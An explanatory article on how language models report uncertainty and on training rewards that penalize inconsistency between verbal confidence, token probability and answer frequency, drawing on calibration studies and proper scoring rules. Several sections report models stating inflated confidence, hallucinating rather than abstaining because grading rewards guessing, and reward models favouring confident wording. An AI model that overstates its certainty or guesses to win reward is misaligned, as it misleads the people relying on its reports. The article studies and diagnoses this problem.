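# Rewards that penalize inconsistent uncertainty reports in language models

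## Uncertainty reports and how models are trained by reward

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, and it can express how sure it is of an answer in more than one way. For example, it can write a percentage beside the answer while internally assigning that answer a very different probability. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using a numerical reward for each response. Most such rewards depend only on whether the answer is right. A newer family of rewards also compares two or more of the model's expressions of uncertainty and scores the response lower if they contradict one another.

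### Five reports on one question

An uncertainty report is anything a model outputs or computes that a reader can take as a statement of how likely something is. Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The answer is St. Louis, but the Games had first gone to Chicago, so a model with patchy knowledge of the subject might well waver between the two. Five reports are then available (the figures are invented):

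| Report | Example | How to get it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point answer | "St. Louis" | Ask for one best guess | Text output |
| Verbal confidence | "70%" | Ask how likely the guess is to be right | Text output |
| Stated distribution | St. Louis 55%, Chicago 35%, another city 10% | Ask for candidate answers with a probability beside each | Text output |
| Token probability | 0.93 | Read off the probability the network gives to the words "St. Louis" | The network's own probabilities |
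| Answer frequency | 8 of 10 | Ask the question ten times and count | Text output, ten runs |

The first three need only a prompt. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for a "best guess and the probability that it is correct", or for several guesses with a probability for each. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error of the top guess from 0.234 to 0.065 (this measure is discussed below). Asking for confidence can also affect the answer itself. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which asking for confidence alongside the reasoning changed the reasoning and lowered accuracy in mathematics.

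At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The token probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "St", "." and "Louis" get 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, the answer gets 0.93. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so a common correction takes the geometric mean, $(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t)^{1/T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. Token probability also covers only one spelling of an answer, so it excludes any probability the network puts on "Saint Louis".

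Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities directly. With a commercial model, the supplier decides whether to return them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT models still return them, Claude models never have, and Google withdrew them between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) may therefore be too optimistic in calling them mostly accessible.

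Measuring answer frequency requires no such access, because the software that runs a model normally picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, so repeated runs differ. The confidence is the share of runs that end in the most common answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this method among those suited to closed models. Ten runs take roughly ten times as much computation as one. The method also requires deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. Tian and colleagues used another language model to decide this, and found that twenty samples did not give meaningfully better calibration than ten.

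### Calibration and its measures

The model in the example has put its chance of being right at 70%, 55%, 93% and 80%. We need many answers to judge whether to trust any of these figures, since a single answer is either right or wrong. A model is calibrated if a fraction $q$ of the answers it gives with confidence $q$ are right. The experiments repeatedly use three measures, which the table illustrates with five answers. The last two columns replace the model's confidences with 0.4 for every answer, which is the fraction of the five that are right.

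| Answer | Outcome | Confidence | Squared error | Flat confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B | wrong (0) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | right (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| D | wrong (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| E | wrong (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.276 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Here it is 0.276, and more than half of the total comes from answer B, a confident mistake. The score is "proper", meaning roughly that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

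Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. The two answers at 0.9 are right half the time, a gap of 0.4. The two at 0.6 have a gap of 0.1, and the single answer at 0.2 has a gap of 0.2. Weighting by bin size gives 0.24.

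AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. It is the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Three are in the right order, one is in the wrong order and two are ties, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The flat column shows why ECE is not enough on its own. Its ECE is exactly 0 and its Brier score is better than the model's, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the confidences are calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%. Low AUROC also occurs in ordinary model output. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at models' unprompted hedging and found none in 75.3% of wrong answers.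 The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to each question, and a program scores them. Training then adjusts the network slightly to make the better-scored responses more likely and the others less likely. Over many thousands of questions, the model drifts towards whatever scores well.

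Much of the recent work uses a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the others in its group. If the rewards in the group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage $A_i = (r_i - m)/\sigma$. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

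Models answering questions with a checkable answer are usually trained with the correctness reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has been very successful at raising accuracy, but it has trouble with uncertainty, as questions the model cannot answer show. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

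Suppose we train a model on such a question with GRPO. Of eight responses, one gives the right date by luck, six give wrong dates, and one says "I don't know". The mean reward is 1/8. The lucky guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38, so the update discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages each wrong date. It also reinforces the lucky guess more than it would reinforce real knowledge, because if the model had known the date and given it all eight times, every reward would equal the mean and nothing would change.

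Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. They compare this to an exam in which a blank and a mistake both earn zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave some, so the incentive to guess is present in the tests developers use to compare models as well as in training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature* by the same four researchers, presents the argument about evaluation.

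The correctness reward depends only on the point answer, but it also changes the other reports. Suppose a model's information favours one answer at 60% and a second at 40%, and that these odds are accurate over many similar questions. Sampling the two answers in those proportions earns an average reward of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, while always giving the more likely answer earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes that answer's frequency and token probability towards 100%, although its chance of being right stays at 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency for a model to concentrate most of its probability on a single output.

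*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that every optimum of the correctness reward puts all probability on one correct response. That seems too strong. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so the proof shows only that such an optimum exists. The 60/40 case does not depend on the stronger claim.

Verbal confidence, by contrast, does not affect the reward. A right answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model writes 5% or 99% beside it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, place the correctness reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum of rewards, but only as the limit of a series of rewards that are increasingly lenient towards overconfidence. The correctness reward by itself favours no stated confidence over any other, so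 it does not correct whatever habit of stating confidence the model brings to training.

### What this training does to confidence

Models tend to report high confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with the correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several paragraphs, and then asked it for verbal confidence. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and AUROC dropped from 0.54 to 0.50. The lower ECE need not mean better confidence reports. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would also have an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE would be 0.37, the share of answers it got wrong. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

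Yaldiz and colleagues found something similar in token probabilities. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on multiple-choice and content-moderation tasks, and measured confidence as the probability of the final word of the decision. GRPO with a correctness reward lowered the smallest model's ECE on commonsense questions from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. They attribute most such reductions to better accuracy, since the confidences were still clustered near 1. Ordinary supervised training on the correct labels lowered the same model's ECE to 7.4 points but improved its accuracy less than GRPO did.

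Before any of this training, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question. On the commonsense questions, the final decision had a probability above 0.99 in between 97.6% and 99.9% of responses, depending on the model. By that point the model has already reached an answer in its written reasoning, and the final word only repeats it. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the model already produces, and hardly any of these had moderate confidence.

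When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A variant of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not emerge from a correctness reward and needs its own training.

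Chat models usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback first, which has a bias of its own. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score serves as the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score responses higher just for confident wording. They took pairs of responses that people had already ranked and gave the reward model each response twice, once with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and once with one from 0 to 3.

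ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, preferred the confident copy 2,884 times to 89 when people had chosen the response, and 2,598 times to 374 when they had rejected it. Leng and colleagues then gave the rejected responses high confidence and the chosen ones low confidence. ArmoRM ranked the rejected response higher in 1,754 cases and the chosen one higher in 1,198. Without the confidence scores, it had ranked the rejected response higher in only 231. A second model, Tulu 2 DPO, had a much milder bias and still preferred the chosen response in most of the reversed pairs, so the strength of the effect depends on the reward model. That a biased reward model leads to an overconfident chat model remains an inference, but a plausible one. The preference-trained models in the study mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the same models before that training had used a wider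 range.

The damage also shows in models that the public can download. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six of them with their versions from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Measured from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ECE was on average 15.8 percentage points higher in the finished assistants. The training accounted for 13.1 of those points and the chat format for 2.7.

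### Scoring the reports together

All of these rewards leave at least some of the five reports unchecked. The correctness reward, for example, depends only on whether the point answer is correct. An obvious fix is to make the reward depend on more than one report at a time. Damani and colleagues do this in their method, RLCR, by subtracting a Brier penalty for the verbal confidence from the correctness reward, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's stated confidence.

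The same idea extends to reports that can't be checked directly against a reference answer. In the Olympics example, the model gave St. Louis 70% when asked for its confidence and 55% when asked for a distribution. A consistency penalty equal to the squared gap would subtract $(0.70 - 0.55)^2 = 0.0225$ from the reward, and training would favour responses with a smaller gap. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing where the Games took place. This is the appeal of the approach but also its weakness, because two reports can agree on a wrong number as easily as on a right one.

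## What it means for a model's uncertainty reports to disagree

A consistency penalty needs an exact definition of disagreement, because training will reduce whatever the penalty measures and may leave all other contradictions in place. Disagreement is hard to define because two reports can contradict each other even when each is well calibrated, and reports that look contradictory can follow from a single sensible set of probabilities.

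### Kinds of disagreement

Here $a$ is the point answer, $c$ is the verbal confidence in $a$, $t$ is the token probability of $a$, and $p(y)$ is the probability the stated distribution gives to an answer $y$. The table lists the main kinds of disagreement, again with invented figures for the 1904 Olympics.

| Disagreement | Example | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point answer against stated distribution | The answer is "Chicago", but the distribution has St. Louis at 55% and Chicago at 35% | $\max_y p(y) - p(a)$ | 0.20 |
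| Verbal confidence against stated distribution | "70%" for St. Louis, but 55% in the distribution | $\lvert c - p(a)\rvert$ | 0.15 |
| Verbal confidence against token probability | "70%" for St. Louis, but a token probability of 0.93 | $\lvert c - t\rvert$ | 0.23 |
| Two wordings of a question | 70% after "Which city hosted the Games?", 50% after "Where did the Games take place?" | $\lvert c_1 - c_2\rvert$ | 0.20 |
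| Negation | "Was it St. Louis?" 70%; "Was it a city other than St. Louis?" 45% | $\lvert P(A) + P(\text{not } A) - 1\rvert$ | 0.15 |
| Exhaustive alternatives | In separate questions, St. Louis 70%, Chicago 40%, any other city 10% | $\lvert \sum_k P(A_k) - 1\rvert$ | 0.20 |
| Conjunction | "St. Louis hosted" 70%; "Chicago was the first choice and St. Louis hosted" 80% | $\max(0,\, P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A))$ | 0.10 |

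The first four rows concern consistency, which is agreement between different reports of the same belief, where "belief" is shorthand for the probability that the reports should convey. The last three concern coherence, which means that a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability. The two overlap, because a model that gives one event two different probabilities also breaks those laws. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test for this alongside the other violations. Any such violation exposes the model to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

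Filbry, Melo and Gal also ask a model related questions, both within one chat and in separate chats. Agreement across separate chats is better evidence that the answers come from a single set of probabilities, because within one chat the model can make its next answer fit the earlier one, which is still in its context.

A model may change its answer as well as its confidence when the prompt changes. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) used one prompt to get verbal confidence and another to get token probability on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in African languages. The two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of questions. On the other 27%, $\lvert c - t\rvert$ would compare the probabilities of two different answers. A careful measurement either holds the answer fixed or counts a change of answer as a disagreement in itself.

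A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests these phrases with a round trip, in which a model turns a number into a phrase and then, in a new prompt, turns the phrase back into a number. If the model turns 62% into "likely" and then "likely" into 75%, the 13-point error need not be a contradiction. A model that uses only a few phrases has to use the same phrase for many numbers, so some error is unavoidable.

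### Consistency, coherence, calibration and accuracy

A forecaster can have any one of these properties and lack another. For example, suppose 50 of 100 mornings are humid and 50 are dry. Rain follows 45 of the humid mornings and 15 of the dry ones, so it rains on 60% of days. The ECE column compares the forecast probability of rain with how often it rained.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain (humid, dry) | Chance of no rain (humid, dry) | Consistent | Coherent | ECE | Accuracy |
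|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90%, 30% | 10%, 70% | Yes | Yes | 0 | 80% |
| Base rate | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | Yes | Yes | 0 | 60% |
| Contrarian | 10%, 70% | 90%, 30% | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 20% |
| Overconfident | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 80% |
| Mismatched negation | 90%, 30% | 40%, 40% | Yes | No | 0 | 80% |
| Mismatched formats | Informed in one format, base rate in the other | Likewise | No | Within each format | 0 | 80% or 60% |

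The contrarian would pay no consistency penalty at all, and it does worse than a coin. Coherence only requires that the numbers fit together.

The forecaster with mismatched negation has the reverse problem. It is perfectly calibrated on both questions, since its 40% for no rain matches the 40 dry days out of 100, but its two probabilities add up to 1.3 on humid mornings and 0.7 on dry ones. These sums average exactly 1, so the inconsistency shows up only in the absolute error for each morning.

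The base-rate forecaster, like the flat confidence of 0.4 in the earlier example, has every property except usefulness. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses such a forecaster to argue that calibration is not enough.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a less obvious case, a forecaster that knows how hard each question is but ignores the answer. It scored very well, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity, the extent to which confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. This forecaster and the base-rate one both score 0. Agreement between a model's uncertainty reports means little if the model would report the same confidence for any answer.

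### Which summary a point answer gives

A point answer contains no probability, so whether it contradicts a distribution depends on which summary of the distribution it is meant to give. Suppose a model gives a football team a 40% chance of scoring no goals, 25% for one, 20% for two and 15% for three. The mode is 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 1.1. Each is a defensible answer to "How many goals will the team score?", and which one is best depends on the scoring function. The measure in the first table treats the mode as the consistent answer, so the penalty is 0.15 for the median and 0.40 for the mean, because the model gives 1.1 goals zero probability.

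A mean can also be an impossible value that rounding won't fix. If a manuscript is equally likely to date from 1250 or 1450, the mean is 1350, a year the distribution rules out. A reader who took 1350 as the most likely date would be off by 100 years.

The most likely answer can also change with the level of detail. Suppose a model assigns 40% to Chicago, 35% to St. Louis and 25% to Kansas City, Missouri. Its best guess for the city is Chicago, which is in Illinois, but its best guess for the state is Missouri, at 60%. Both answers follow from the same distribution, even though they seem to contradict each other.

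It can also be reasonable to act on an unlikely outcome when one mistake is worse than the other. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a dangerous infection may rightly treat it. If missing the infection does ten times as much harm as treating a healthy patient, the expected harm is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ from treating and $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ from waiting. The same reasoning applies to quantities. Someone for whom each minute late is nine times as bad as each minute early should plan for the 90th percentile of the travel time, well above the median.

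A mismatch between a model's point answer and its reported distribution is a contradiction only for a given way of summarizing the distribution and weighing errors. A question used to penalize such mismatches should specify both, for example by asking for the single most likely city and saying that all mistakes count equally.

Economists encountered this problem in people long before language models could answer questions. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks participants for point predictions of US growth and inflation, and for the probability that each will fall within each of several ranges. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares each forecaster's point predictions with the probabilities the same forecaster gave.

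Probabilities assigned to ranges of outcomes only bound the mean and median. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to growth between 0 and 1%, 50% to growth between 1 and 2%, and 30% to growth between 2 and 3%. The mean must then lie between 1.1% and 2.1%, and the median between 1% and 2%. A point prediction of 1.9% could be the mean or the median, but 2.4% is too high to be either.

Most of the real point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. Carelessness alone would produce errors in both directions. This tendency might come from optimism that affects single numbers more than distributions, or from forecasters who lose more by being too pessimistic than by being too optimistic. A penalty on the mismatch between point prediction and distribution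 would treat both cases alike, although the second is a rational response to unequal losses.

### Verbal confidence against token probability

Language models' stated confidence differs widely from their internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on eight classification tasks, comparing the confidence each model stated on a scale from 0 to 10 with the probability it assigned to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135.

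Two confidence reports can be close without being correlated. If both are near 1 on every question, the gap between them is tiny, but the correlation may still be zero. Zhang and colleagues found a higher average correlation in models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, than in the versions without it (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the two reports was also larger in the tuned models (0.271 against 0.241), as was the ECE of verbal confidence (0.287 against 0.191). Anyone who claims that a training method "aligns" verbal with internal confidence therefore needs to specify which of these measures it improved.

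A model's verbal confidence and token probability can differ widely on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined models that answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Their verbal confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probability for the same questions, depending on the model. For these models, the token probabilities were much closer to actual accuracy.

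An answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so there is no single value to compare with the model's verbal confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers of five open models on four datasets, kept each answer and its verbal confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer. The answers had a mean token probability of 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, but 0.149 after the question alone. This may be partly because a chat model given only the question tends to begin with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a reply that starts with the answer.

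The change of context altered how token probability ranked the answers, as well as its level. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of verbal confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which report ranked answers better, by a margin beyond statistical noise. A reward that compares verbal confidence with token probability must therefore measure token probability in a fixed context, or the penalty will depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of prompt.

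### The same question in other words

Two studies of rewording changed different parts of the prompt and measured uncertainty differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Xia and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on 11 models. They compared confidence only where the answers had the same meaning. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, verbal confidence had a standard deviation of just 0.02 across wordings. Matta and colleagues reworded the question itself, for 1,500 facts, and measured how often Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking gave each answer over 16 runs. The frequency of the most common answer differed by 0.163 on average between two wordings.

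Part of the explanation is that verbal confidence hardly changes in response to anything. On PopQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61, and its sensitivity to the meaning of the answer was only 0.07. In the experiment with Qwen, it shifted by only 0.025 between wordings because nearly all the reported values were close to 100%.

Answer frequency contains sampling noise. For an answer with a true frequency of 70%, two batches of 16 runs would differ by about 0.13 on average even with identical wording. Noise could therefore account for much of the 0.163, but probably not for all of the sensitivity to wording. When Matta and colleagues tested six models, the spread between wordings grew from 0.438 to 0.508 as they raised the number of runs from 4 to 16. If the spread were only noise, it should have shrunk.

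### Logically related questions

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) has the cleanest measurements for negation and exhaustive alternatives. It compares Jev, a "typed-decision" model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

The test had 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items the label is the logical relation between two sentences (entailment, neutral or contradiction), and in 60 it is the conclusion of a medical study. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked once per item which label applies. The checks do not require knowing the right label.

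Probabilities were read from Qwen in two ways: the network's probability that its first token is "yes", and the probability that the model writes out.

| Check | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in P(label) + P(not label) = 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of P(label) + P(not label) − 1 | 0 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Statement and negation on the same side of 50% | 0% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |
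| Sum of the three labels, from separate questions | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice probability | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 | not tested |

Judged by its first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. On average, it gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". When it wrote its probabilities out, the average error was less than half as large and leaned the other way, towards accepting both. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how the probability is read, and a single figure for Qwen's coherence would mean very little.

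Jev's more extreme probabilities leave less room for error, but they don't fully explain its advantage over the first-token readout. When Li, He and Li compared only pairs where both systems gave the statement a similar probability, Jev's error was 0.028 and the readout's was 0.257. The comparison with Qwen's written probabilities is closer. Qwen's were off by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but in those cases they were off by much more than Jev's.

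Jev also illustrates how coherence and calibration overlap. When exactly one of three labels applies, the three probabilities must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is both an incoherence and a calibration error, and one can find it without an answer key.

In the most quoted result on coherence, models assigned lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31.0% of the time. The result comes from CoherenceBench, a set of tests that Matta and colleagues described in a conference abstract. They used questions that chain two facts together, such as "What is the capital of Anna Roux's home country?" (an invented example). They compared the models' confidence on the full question with their confidence on the second step alone, which should be easier because the prompt had already supplied the correct country.

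The figure is for answer frequency in the one Qwen model. For verbal confidence it was 4.9%, which Matta and colleagues attribute to saturation, since two numbers near 100% leave little room for them to be in the wrong order.

The test also seems too strict. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Roux comes from France, but she comes from Burkina Faso, and the model is only 60% sure of Burkina Faso's capital. Its confidence is then about 0.9 in "Paris" for the full question and 0.6 for the second step, which is consistent with the laws of probability. Confidence in the full question only has to be no higher than the average confidence in the second step across every country the model considers possible, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. CoherenceBench checks second-step confidence only for the correct country. Some of the 31% could therefore be coherent answers from a model that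 is wrong about the first fact, and sampling noise will have added other cases.

Another result from the same tests is harder to explain away. Matta and colleagues collected the different answers that the model gave to the same factual question over 16 runs, and asked it how likely each was to be right. Competing answers can't all be right, so the confidences should add up to 1. They missed 1 by 5.06 on average, so they typically added up to about 6.

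If someone bets using incoherent probabilities like these, an opponent can guarantee a profit at their expense. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), forecasts from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of 100 stock-days.

A model's answers may be less coherent than its internal state. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) read probabilities from the internal activations of 12 models using a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones. They checked whether the probabilities of two statements, and of one given the other, could come from a single distribution. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. Some of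 this coherence may come from the probe, which was trained on correct labels and then calibrated.

### Random wobble and persistent incoherence

Two answers from the same model may disagree just because its answers vary from one request to the next. Li, He and Li checked this by sending every question to Jev twice. They calculated that a perfectly coherent system with the same variation would have a negation error of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's 0.064. Sensitivity to wording could also account for some of the negation error, since Jev's probabilities differed by 0.060 on average when the same event was described as "not X" and as "either Y or Z".

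Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates the two components for seven leading models. The test is the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event equals its probability in each possible case, weighted by how likely the case is:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is either careful or careless, and the model must judge which from the source's track record. The correct probability that the source is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$. Potash asked the model for each number in a separate chat, then compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers.

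The gap is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. A model that got every part right but answered 0.40 directly would have a gap of 0.41.

To isolate wobble, Potash put some of the questions in three wordings. Let $r_{ik}$ be the gap on question $i$ in wording $k$, and $\bar r_i$ its average over the three wordings. The noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the gap between wordings of the same question. The size of the persistent part is then

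$$\sqrt{\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\Bigr)}$$

where the subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one question would give a persistent part of 0.29. Gaps of 0.4, −0.4 and 0.1 have the same average size but would give 0.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
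| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but more of Gemini's remains when the questions are reworded. Asking GLM several times and averaging its answers would remove much of its disagreement, but Gemini's answers would still be inconsistent. The persistent part is a root mean square, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek. The intervals are wide, so the order of the models in the last column is only a rough guide.

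GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of less than two percentage points. All seven models also passed the simpler check that the probabilities of the possible cases sum to 1, with a median error of at most 0.02. This is much better than Qwen's first-token performance, though Potash's models could reason before answering and Qwen could not. Filbry, Melo and Gal also found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason and run code. But more reasoning does not guarantee more coherence. When one wording of Potash's questions led to longer reasoning than another, the gap was no smaller.

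Within every model, larger gaps between its answers went with larger errors against the true probability (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. The gap is still a usable warning sign when nobody knows the right answer.

The gap between a model's direct answer and the sum of its parts can't be used on its own to tell which is less accurate. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, Gemini's direct answers were off by 1.68 log-odds on average, and its sums by 1.25. Haiku's direct answers were off by only 0.89, and its sums by 1.41. A penalty on the gap alone could therefore pull Haiku's direct answers towards its less accurate sums.

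## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

To tell which of two conflicting reports is closer to the truth, a score has to compare each with what happened. Under some of these scores, called proper scoring rules, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. One example, the Brier score, dates from 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed proper scoring rules into a principled way of assessing probabilistic forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

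### A score for one probability

Let $y$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, let $q$ be the reported probability, and let $s(y,q)$ be the loss. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$L(p,q) = p\,s(1,q) + (1-p)\,s(0,q)$$

The rule is proper if, for every $p$, no report has a lower expected loss than $q=p$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. In training, $p$ is how often the event is true among cases the model can't tell apart.

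The proof for the Brier score takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned} p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 &= q^2-2pq+p \\ &= (q-p)^2+p(1-p) \end{aligned}$$

The report affects only the first term, which is zero only at $q=p$. The second term is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects, because the outcome is uncertain. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event has probability 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, and reporting 0.65 gives 0.2425. A misreport adds the square of its error to the expected loss, so small exaggerations add very little.

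The absolute difference $|q-y|$ is an improper score. Its expected value is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p+(1-2p)q$, which is linear in $q$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. With $p=0.6$, the expected loss is 0.48 for the honest report, 0.47 for 0.65 and 0.40 for 1. A forecaster minimizes the expected loss by claiming certainty whenever the probability is above one half.

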